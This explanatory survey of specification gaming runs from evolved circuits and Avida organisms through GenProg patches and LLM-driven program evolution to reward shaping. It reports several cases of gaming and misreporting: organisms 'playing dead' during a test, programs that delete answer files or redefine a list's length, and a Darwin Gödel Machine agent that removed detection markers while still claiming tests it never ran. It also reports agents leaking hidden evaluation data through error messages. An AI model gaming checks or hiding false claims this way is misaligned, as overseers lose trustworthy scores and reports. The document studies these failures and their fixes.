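The circuit worked much better with new frequencies. At its usual temperature, it gave a steady 5 volts for all frequencies above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for all those below about 1.6 kHz, although it had been tested on only two tones during evolution.

Thompson also loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, that the design did not transfer to a different chip either.

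Newer experiments show how much nominally identical chips can differ. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, onto four chips of one modern model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, or about 6 per cent. An oscillator they had evolved on one chip varied far more, producing no output on two of the others and running at a completely different frequency on the third.

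Thompson's circuit performed its task under the conditions in which he tested it. Its failures under other conditions were failures of competence, because the circuit did not start pursuing a different goal when it overheated. Thompson wrote that "no more could reasonably be expected of it", and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures.

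He later tried a smaller version of this. According to Gordon and Bentley, he let the final population evolve further on five chips kept at the limits of the temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions that the circuit would have to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that the same approach also produced a tone discriminator on a current chip.

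### A radio that scored as an oscillator

Paul Layzell took up the idea that an evolved circuit could get its timing from stray physical properties. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) suggests that Thompson's circuit may have relied on parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended capacity of wires and transistors to store charge. An oscillator normally gets its timing from a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any.

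His apparatus, the Evolvable Motherboard, was a circuit board with a matrix of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in a vast number of ways. The target was a steady 25 kHz signal. For outputs above 60 Hz, the fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

The formula rewards output amplitude (a), a steady frequency, and an average frequency close to the target. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency f equals the target, and k is a constant.

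Layzell rewarded amplitude as well as oscillation because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on, so he gave credit for any strong output, even noise. He also scored outputs below 60 Hz on amplitude alone, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also achieved high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from the computers in the laboratory. Each fitness measurement consisted of 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart, and over those 2 milliseconds the radio signals were steady enough to score well.

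If a circuit picks up a signal that stays at 20 kHz for those 2 milliseconds, the ratio is 1 and the last bracket is 25 − 5 = 20, so the signal scores 80 per cent of the maximum for frequency. A circuit that generated the same signal itself would get the same score, because the formula doesn't take into account where the output came from.

A radio needs an aerial, and these circuits used the circuit board's copper tracks as one, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

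A longer measurement would have caught these circuits, since their frequency wandered, but not a circuit that relayed a steadier broadcast. Shielding the board from radio waves during the test would have been more reliable. Whitley and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored their oscillators on the number of pulses in one second. The best circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. The pulse count was correct in the test, but later measurements were up to 100 Hz off target. Layzell's formula would have penalised the uneven timing, but it had no term for the source of the signal.

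Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody regarded as part of the experiment. In some earlier runs, the circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell reloaded one of these circuits, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the switches in their original order. Its behaviour apparently depended on an electrical charge left by that sequence.

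Bird and Layzell regard the radio as a success, because their paper is about how new sense organs could evolve. They argue that a simulation could not have produced it, since a programmer has to decide beforehand which outside influences can affect a circuit. The evolved creatures that exploited faulty simulators show that a programmer may include more than they realise, but a simulated circuit still cannot pick up radio waves if the program contains none. Moving from simulation to hardware therefore removes the loopholes created by simulator faults but adds others created by the physical surroundings, which are harder to list in advance.

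### Digital organisms that played dead

A digital organism is a short computer program that copies itself. Occasional copying errors act as mutations, and the copies compete for processor time. There is no fitness function in the usual sense, because a program that copies itself faster leaves more descendants. Researchers can still favour particular abilities by giving extra resources to programs that perform small calculations. *Evolution of an Adaptive Sleep Response in Digital Organisms* (2007) describes one such task in Avida, a system for experiments with digital organisms. The organism reads two numbers, combines them bit by bit with the logical operation AND, and outputs the result.

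Charles Ofria used digital organisms to study evolution at high mutation rates, where fast copying matters less because mutations can ruin most of the copies. For example, a program that makes three copies of itself but loses two to mutations leaves one working descendant, while a slower program that makes two copies and loses a quarter of them leaves 1.5 on average. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes an experiment by Claus Wilke, Ofria and colleagues with 40 pairs of populations, in which one of each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. They confirmed their prediction that selection favours the group of related programs with the highest average replication rate, even if another group contains the fastest individual. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest", according to Caltech.

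In related work, Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutations separately from the advantage of performing tasks, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving at all. Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, describe how he set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. The system deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

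Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time, while organisms in the main population received random ones. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they read the test inputs. They passed the test because their measured replication rate was zero, which was no higher than their parents'. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

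The account includes no code from the organisms, but two separate mutations could have been enough to evade the test. The first could make a program stop copying itself when it reads the test numbers. This would barely affect its replication in the main population, where those numbers rarely appear, and the mutant would pass the test because it would seem slower than its parent. A second mutation could then let the program perform a rewarded task. The new mutant would also pass, because its replication rate in the test would be zero, the same as its parent's. Ofria's test rejected only mutants whose replication rate increased. If it had also rejected mutants that did not copy themselves at all, it would have caught these programs, though perhaps not one that merely slowed down.

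Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were random in the same way as those in the main population. The organisms could no longer use the inputs to detect the test, but replication rates kept rising. They were now performing the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program can do this without its own random number generator, for example by performing a task only when the first input is odd.

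A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p on each occasion, independently, and the test deletes it if it performs the task there. It passes with probability 1 − p. The chance that it passes and then performs the task on its next opportunity in the main population is

p(1 − p)

An organism never passes if it always performs the task, and gains nothing by passing if it never does. If p is the probability that it performs the task, the product p(1 − p) is highest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9.

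The real optimum was probably above one half, since a mutant that passes can benefit many times before it or its descendants face another test. More testing lowers the optimum. If an organism must first pass m independent tests, the probability that it passes them all and then performs the task is p(1 − p)^m, which is highest at p = 1/(m + 1). With nine tests, the best value of p is 0.1, and the chance of success is about 4 per cent. Repeating the test therefore makes evasion much less likely to succeed, but never reduces the chance to zero, and it favours organisms that perform the task more rarely.

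Ofria's final fix dropped the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he now measured replication where its speed gave organisms an advantage, so they could no longer avoid removal by replicating slowly only during the test.

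### What selection through a test does

A test that deletes fast-copying mutants can leave behind those it fails to detect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 mutants copy themselves faster than their parents, and one of those 100 happens to be slow on the test inputs. The test deletes the other 99, leaving 900 ordinary mutants and one hidden fast one. The test looks very successful because the share of fast mutants has fallen from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

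If the hidden mutant doubles in number each generation while the ordinary organisms only replace themselves, after ten generations there are 1,024 copies of the hidden mutant and still 900 ordinary organisms. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern Ofria saw, in which replication rates held steady and then rose. By deleting the mutants that replicated fast in the test, the test also removed the hidden mutant's strongest competitors.

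Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms were in effect "playing dead" in front of something like a predator. The phrase describes the result well, but the organisms needed no intention to deceive. They did not have to represent the test, the experimenter or their own chances of survival. Mutations produced programs that responded to inputs in different ways, the test removed some of them, and the rest multiplied, as would happen even if the programs differed purely by luck. Language models that recognise evaluations may be different, since they have learned a great deal about evaluations, but behaving well only during a test is not by itself evidence of a plan.

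Selection can favour behaving differently during a test only if candidates vary in how they behave inside and outside it, the test decides which of them survive, and the behaviour it penalises is an advantage elsewhere. Thompson scored his circuits on the behaviour he wanted, so they had nothing to gain by behaving differently outside the test. They came to depend on the test conditions only because nothing penalised that dependence. Ofria's organisms did gain by behaving differently outside the test, which is why his first repair was not enough.

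### Food, poison, food, poison

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune found that evolved neural networks had avoided a learning task altogether. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulated agents in the study met a series of objects, each edible or poisonous, and received a reward or punishment for eating them. Each object appeared several times, so an agent could learn which ones were safe. Ellefsen's team randomly reassigned which objects were edible in every generation, so that evolution could not build the answers into the networks from birth.

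Some of the highest-scoring networks had almost no internal neurons or connections and used little of the information about the objects, yet they seemed able to tell food from poison. The researchers found that their program always alternated food and poison. A network could therefore do the opposite of what its last reward suggested, eating one item and leaving the next, without identifying either.

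This shortcut could outperform real learning. An agent that has to learn which objects are poisonous by trying each one will make four mistakes if there are four poisonous objects. A network that follows the alternation needs to make at most one mistake, at the start, to find out where it is in the sequence. It also needs far fewer connections, so a high-scoring network is easier to evolve.

The researchers had blocked one way of avoiding the task when they reassigned the objects, much as Layzell had blocked mains hum. They blocked the other by randomising the order in which the objects appeared. This worked because a network that ignored the objects could now do no better than guess. Randomising the inputs had not stopped Ofria's organisms, because a mutant that passed the test by chance could then copy itself faster than the rest.

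## Programs evolved to pass tests, from GenProg to search driven by language models

Evolutionary algorithms can produce computer programs as well as bodies and circuits, and the obvious way to score a program is to run it on a set of tests. In 2009 Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues used this method to repair software automatically. Their system, GenProg, starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It then searches for a patch, a small change to the code, that makes every test pass.

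### How GenProg breeds a patch

GenProg first records which program statements run during each test. Statements that run only in failing tests are the most likely to contain the bug, so GenProg edits them most often. It is less likely to edit statements that also run in passing tests, and it doesn't edit those that no failing test runs.

A candidate patch is a list of edits, each of which deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with another. GenProg never composes a new statement, so it relies on the code it needs already existing elsewhere in the program. This assumption is reasonable for common faults, because a programmer who forgot to check for a missing file in one place has probably remembered to do so in another.

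In each generation, GenProg applies the candidate patches, compiles the resulting programs and runs the tests. Lehman and colleagues describe the fitness function as the number of tests passed. Published versions also gave extra weight to the tests that the original program failed, roughly

F = (old tests still passed) + 10 × (failing tests now passed)

Patches with higher scores produce more offspring, which combine the edits of two parents and add a few random ones. The search stops when a patch passes every test, and GenProg then removes any edits the patch doesn't need to pass them.

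The engineer wants a correct program, and F is only a proxy for that. Programmers write tests to catch the mistakes that other programmers make, so the tests may not catch a sorting routine that returns nothing, because no programmer would submit one.

### Full marks for broken programs

GenProg produced exactly that when MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in order, and the patched program returned an empty list every time. Written out, such a test looks something like this:

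```
function passes(output):
    for each pair of neighbours (a, b) in output:
        if a > b: return false
    return true
```

An empty list has no neighbours to compare, so the loop never runs and the function returns true. The patch is also easy to find, because exiting the program early takes one edit, while a real repair needs the right statement in the right place.

A check on the length would stop the empty list, but not a program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The missing requirement is that sorting only rearranges the numbers it receives:

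```
function passes(input, output):
    for each pair of neighbours (a, b) in output:
        if a > b: return false
    for each value v in input or output:
        if count(v, output) ≠ count(v, input): return false
    return true
```

Comparing the output with a stored correct answer would also work, as long as the stored answer remains in place. In other experiments that Lehman and colleagues report, the fitness function rewarded programs for matching target outputs kept in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly received perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, the code was clearly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks to every candidate when the files were missing. A function that counts mismatches across the expected lines would do this, for instance, if it treated a missing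 file as an empty one.

Sims's falling towers spread because they scored higher than their competitors. The program that deleted the files gained no such advantage, because the deletion gave its competitors perfect scores too. Running one randomly edited program once made the scores meaningless for the whole population.

In another project, the fitness function limited the processor time a program could use, so that runaway computations would not delay the search. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time because a sleeping program isn't computing. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both sleeping and looping programs. In all three cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or prohibiting the behaviour.

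GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 real bugs in a benchmark. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Martin Rinard and colleagues re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two bugs. Most of the others amounted to deleting functionality. Some had passed because the test scripts checked only whether the program exited normally, not what it printed.

### When a language model writes the mutations

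Most of GenProg's random edits break the program. In a newer family of systems, a language model writes the edits instead. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are open versions of the same idea. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that returns the scores. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

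OpenEvolve keeps its programs in a MAP-Elites grid, like the one that held the six-legged robot's gaits. To make a new candidate, it picks a parent program and puts its code into a prompt with a few other programs that scored well or are unusual. The language model generates a change to the parent's code. OpenEvolve applies the change, runs the evaluator, and stores the new program if it is the best of its type so far. Several such populations, called islands, evolve side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs. The language model does not change during the search, unlike models whose weights are trained on coding tasks.

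An evolved program can affect its evaluator in ways that a walking gait cannot, because it usually runs on the same computer as the code that scores it, and often in the same process. It can delete files, leave data in memory, return an unexpected type of object, or exit with an error message whose text it controls. A gait affects its score only through the simulated movements that the fitness function measures. Even Sims's swimmers, which exploited errors in the physics, could not rewrite the simulator.

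GenProg could exploit such openings only if statements already in the program happened to make the exploit possible. A language model has learned from a lot of code, including tests, and can write a new function in one edit. An exploit that would take many lucky mutations in GenProg may therefore take a language model only one edit.

### A missing cut and a false length

In August 2026, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, printed the code of one such exploit. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, which is a word or part of a word. This store, the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel's team used OpenEvolve to look for a rule that discards most of the cache while losing as little accuracy as possible. The evolved program received a budget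 of k tokens and had to return the positions of the tokens to keep. The last step should have been

return argpartition(scores, −k)[−k:]

The function `argpartition` rearranges all the positions so that the k with the highest scores come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. In two of four runs, a mutation removed `[-k:]`. The programs then returned every position, only reordered, so the cache kept every token. The evaluator never compared the number of positions with the budget, so both runs reported 95.6 points on a benchmark of long prompts, the same as with no compression.

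Poudel's team restored the cut, discarding 88 per cent of the cache, and retested the two programs. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV, an existing rule designed by people, scored 69.2.

The same deletion appeared in a longer run, in a part of the file that the team had meant to lock. Comments in the code marked the boundary, but OpenEvolve did not enforce it when applying the model's edits, and its standard prompt did not mention it. At iteration 1,073 the leading program had legitimately scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best rule the team had found. By iteration 1,264 a program that used the exploit and kept everything had taken the lead, and the search had discarded the earlier one.

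Dropping [−k:] is a slip that any programmer might make, and selection would have favoured it even if the language model had not predicted its effect on the score. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a case that is harder to explain as a slip. In their study, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and one reported that a run had created its own type of list and redefined what its length meant.

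This is possible because Python's len(x) calls a function attached to the object x. For built-in lists, that function returns the number of items, but a program can define a new type of list whose function returns any whole number. If an evaluator rewards long lists, a program could give it a list of three points with a reported length of 600, and the evaluator would give the wrong score even though its code hadn't been changed. The mathematician's account is a single sentence without code or scores, so it shows that this kind of exploit occurred but not how much difference it made.

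### Borrowed answers, missing markers and crashed servers

A program can also get the right answer without computing it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside users tested the kernels within days and found that one advertised as about 150 times faster was about three times slower.

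Sakana AI confirmed that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it bypass the correctness check. Users concluded that the evaluator had probably computed the correct answer first and then released the memory that held it. A kernel given the same memory for its output could leave the contents untouched and appear to have calculated them almost instantly. The company apologised, tightened the evaluation code and said it would revise its results.

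The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one to modify itself, and tests the result on programming problems. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run, so the researchers tried to evolve agents that did this less. Their score relied on special markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims, but the agents could change the code that wrote the markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing that code, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. It still made false claims, but the detector could no longer find them. The researchers discovered this by examining the modified code.

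A scoring program can count missing evidence as success. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts with which it attacked its own defences. In early runs, some of the evolved attacks were so long that they crashed the servers running the model. The scoring code counted the lack of a response as a successful attack, much as the empty list and the deleted answer files had earned full marks. Kramár's team changed the code to count it as a failure.

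Kramár's team had a subtler problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design the probes themselves. A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so some designs look better than they are, and the effect grows with the number of designs tried. The run tried about 2,500. If that many equally good designs each got a score with a random error of standard deviation σ, the highest score would on average be about 3.5σ too high. The team believes that much of the run's early improvement was luck of this kind. They reduced the problem by training each design several times and averaging the scores, which shrinks the error to σ/√m for m repetitions. The search still closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe on separate test data, so much of the improvement was real.

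### An audit that searched for exploits

Most of these exploits came to light because someone noticed a strange score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) reported a systematic search for exploits in the records of its own experiments. In the AgenticEvolve system, a language-model agent runs each island and can write and run its own experiments between official evaluations. Two of the tasks, packing items into bins as they arrive and scheduling jobs on machines, used hidden test data. The programs ran without a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and the agents were barred from other files only by their instructions.

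The agents had many opportunities to break this rule, because 120 of the 131 failed evaluations in the packing and scheduling runs returned an error message that gave the evaluator's location on the computer. Peng's team searched the code, outputs and recorded reasoning of 90 runs, along with 13 earlier attempts, and reviewed every suspicious item by hand. They found no program that had used the location or read a file outside its own directory.

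Three scripts tried to reconstruct the hidden data, for example by testing many starting values for the random number generator, and all three failed. One run reported reproducing the hidden items, but only 1.1 per cent of the sizes matched. The sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, so guessing would have matched about one in 81, or 1.2 per cent.

Some programs also used error messages to get around a restriction. Peng's team had removed the experiment tool from some runs to measure how much it helped. In one of these runs, a program simulated about 150 packing rules on data it had generated itself, then deliberately raised an error that contained the rankings. This gave the agent the results of an experiment it was not supposed to be able to run, but none of the hidden data.

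The agents did get forbidden data in an earlier run on a different task, which was to recover an equation from measurements. After an error message revealed the evaluator's location, programs found the training file, loaded it, and returned the results of their calculations in further error messages. One result was a frequency in the equation that was hard to find by other means, and it spread to the other islands.

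Peng's team replaced all the runs in that group. They cut the error reports to a single line and rejected programs that tried to open files or load most software libraries. In the new equation runs, 14 submissions still tried to extract information from the evaluation, but the attempts no longer worked. This is better evidence for the defences than the clean audit of packing and scheduling, where the agents may not have tried the exposed location.

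### What separated the evaluators that held

Hidden test cases reveal programs that work only on the examples used to select them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four open systems, about half of them on problems from programming contests. They took the programs that had set new best scores on the public tests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were checked on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, where OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

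All of this can happen without a bug in the evaluator, because selection on a fixed set of examples favours programs that suit those examples. Peng's packing rules generalised better. The rules evolved with one of the language models used on average 3.4 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum on the hidden data and 3.7 per cent more on new data. The standard rule they started from used about 6.5 per cent more on both.

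Hidden tests do not help if the check itself is wrong. A program that always returns an empty list will pass every hidden test that checks only whether the output is in order. The evaluator also needs an output contract, a set of conditions that every answer must meet before it is scored. After the cache exploit, Poudel's team required programs of that type to return exactly the permitted number of positions, all different and all within the prompt. Programs that broke these conditions were invalid and could not enter the archive, however accurate they seemed. For the redefined list, the evaluator could have copied the numbers into an ordinary list in a separate process and counted them there.

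Some mathematical problems allow an exact check. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. It described the arrangement as a set of points with whole-number coordinates, one for the direction of each sphere. The arrangement is valid if every two different points x and y satisfy

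|x − y|² ≥ M

where M is the largest squared distance of any point from the centre. The centre, x and y form a triangle. The condition makes the side between x and y at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the centre is at least 60 degrees, which is exactly what two neighbouring spheres need to avoid overlapping. Both sides of the inequality are whole numbers, so no rounding error can let an overlap through. But the guarantee covers only what the evaluator checks. If it tested every pair exactly and then asked a redefined list for its length, it could still report a false record.

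Most tasks have no exact check, so someone has to look at what the program does. The mathematicians in Bäuerle's study usually examined pictures of the objects their programs had constructed, because the programs could be more than 1,000 lines long. Before each experiment, a language model also searched the set-up for known kinds of exploit. It caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared during the runs. Language models that act as judges can also be misled. Dharna and colleagues describe one that labelled programming puzzles by repeating false claims in the code's comments.

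Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run and tracking measurements that the search does not optimise. If the score rises while these lag behind, they look for the reason before starting a longer run. Poudel's team could have used a simpler warning sign, since a program that has really discarded most of the cache should score worse than one that has kept all of it.

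## Rewards for partial progress and game scores: the bicycle that circled and the boat that never finished

In NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. This goal is unambiguous, and a program can easily detect when the player achieves it. But Dharna and colleagues explain that success is so rare that an agent rewarded for nothing else has nothing to learn from. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

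The RL update rule described earlier changes the policy in proportion to G − b, the reward received minus the reward normally expected. If every attempt fails, both rewards are zero and the policy stays the same, however close some attempts came. Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. If it also gets a small reward after each correct choice, it can learn the choices one by one, finding each in about four tries on average.

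Designers therefore add shaping rewards, extra rewards for partial progress. Layzell's evolving circuits earned credit for any strong output, which served the same purpose.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

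The agent could keep collecting reward by circling because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalised for moving away. Suppose it earns one point for every metre it gets nearer to the goal. A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings it 60 metres nearer during one part of the lap and takes it 60 metres further away during the rest, so each lap of about 188 metres earns 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, but only once. The circling bicycle passes that total on its 17th lap and can continue earning points.

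Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the agent to approach the goal, but they rewarded it for moving closer without subtracting points for moving away, so its total reward did not measure how far it had got.

### A bonus that cancels over a lap

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, typically a higher one for situations closer to the goal. It also uses the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value. The shaping reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

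F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If γ is 1, this is the change in potential, so the agent gains points when it approaches the goal and loses the same number when it retreats.

A loop of three positions, with numbers adapted from Klassen's lecture, shows the difference between the faulty bonus and the potential-based one. Position A is far from the goal, B is nearer and C is next to it. The agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 100 for stepping from C to the goal. It can also ride from C back to A. The faulty bonus gives 3 points for each step towards the goal and nothing for riding back. The potential-based bonus uses Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, with γ = 1.

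| Step | Cost of the step | Faulty bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +6 | 0 |

A lap gains a net 3 points with the faulty bonus, so riding one more lap before going to the goal always raises the total. With the potential-based bonus, a lap loses 3 points, just as it would with no bonus.

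The bonuses also cancel when the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the three bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. Discounted to the start of the lap, they add up to 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.

The general argument is just as short. Add up the discounted bonuses along any path from s₀ to s_T. Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

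As the path gets longer, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount and cannot change which one is best. If the task ends at a goal, the designer can set the potential there to zero, which makes the total exactly −Φ(s₀). Klassen points out that the same reasoning applies to policies that are good but not optimal, since the difference in value between any two policies stays the same.

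Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also safe.) Other bonuses can still be harmless, but their form alone cannot guarantee it.

Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, estimates the future reward for each action in each situation. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for each situation s and giving no bonus. This helps explain the result, because the shaping acts as a first guess about which situations are promising, and experience then corrects the guess. The bicycle agent could keep collecting its faulty bonus by circling, so more experience only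 made circling look better.

A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning, as Wiewiora warns. The best potential would be the true value of each situation, but a designer who knew those values would not need RL. Ng's team used rough estimates instead. In one test, an agent crossed a grid on which each move went in the intended direction about 80 per cent of the time. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and set the potential to minus that number. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Flags stayed collected, so the agent could not earn credit for the same flag twice.

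### What a correct bonus cannot repair

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the main reward, so if that reward favours the wrong behaviour, shaping preserves that behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. It turned the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top. The reward was wrong even for a single movement, so the arm did not need to repeat a loop to exploit it. Krčah's inverted poles resulted from a similar mistake, since his formula also tracked one part of a body that could turn over.

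If the designers had turned this height into a potential and given no other reward, every policy would have received the same total, so neither flipping the block nor stacking it would have earned the agent more. A potential-based bonus is harmless because it contains no information about which outcome the designers want, so the main reward has to supply that information.

### The boat that never finished

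OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of a wrong main reward. Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, used it as the reward, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

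The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still about 20 per cent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

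Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward. On that reading, the main objective is to finish the race, and the mistake is that the shaping reward is not a difference of potentials, as the theorem requires. If it were, the boat could not return to the same place with the same targets standing and keep the points it had earned. OpenAI, however, describes the targets as the source of the game's own score. Since that score was the reward, there was no correct main reward for the targets to distort.

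OpenAI's description fits the set-up better, and it also calls for a different fix. If a designer kept the score and added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course, the agent might explore more of the course early in training, but the theorem guarantees that circling in the lagoon would still be the best policy. The designer would have to change the score itself, for example by counting each target only once.

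A bonus for finishing might also work, but it would have to be surprisingly large. Suppose the loop earns r points per step on average and can go on forever. Its discounted value is

r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

Now suppose the finish line is n steps away, finishing earns a bonus B, and the race then ends. Leaving aside any points along the way, finishing is worth γⁿB. Looping is therefore better whenever

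B < r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Take a loop that earns 1 point per step and a finish line 100 steps away.

| Discount factor γ | Value of looping forever | Share of the bonus that counts | Bonus needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | about 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 273 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90% | about 1,105 |

An agent with a low discount factor barely values a finish line 100 steps away, while an agent with a high one values it almost fully but also values all the future laps. For a finish line n steps away, the required bonus is smallest when the discount factor γ is n/(n + 1). Even then, it is about 2.7 times what the loop would earn during the trip to the finish line, a ratio that approaches e as n grows. A designer who treats the bonus as a prize for winning and sets it at about the value of the targets on the course could easily make it too small.

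These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the discount factor or the value of each target. Real games also have time limits. In a game of T steps without discounting, looping earns rT points, so it beats racing whenever rT exceeds the total points from the course and the finishing bonus. A longer time limit therefore favours the loop.

Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged differently or the course had no lagoon. The same scoring rule might have worked on another track, so a designer cannot judge the rule just by reading it.

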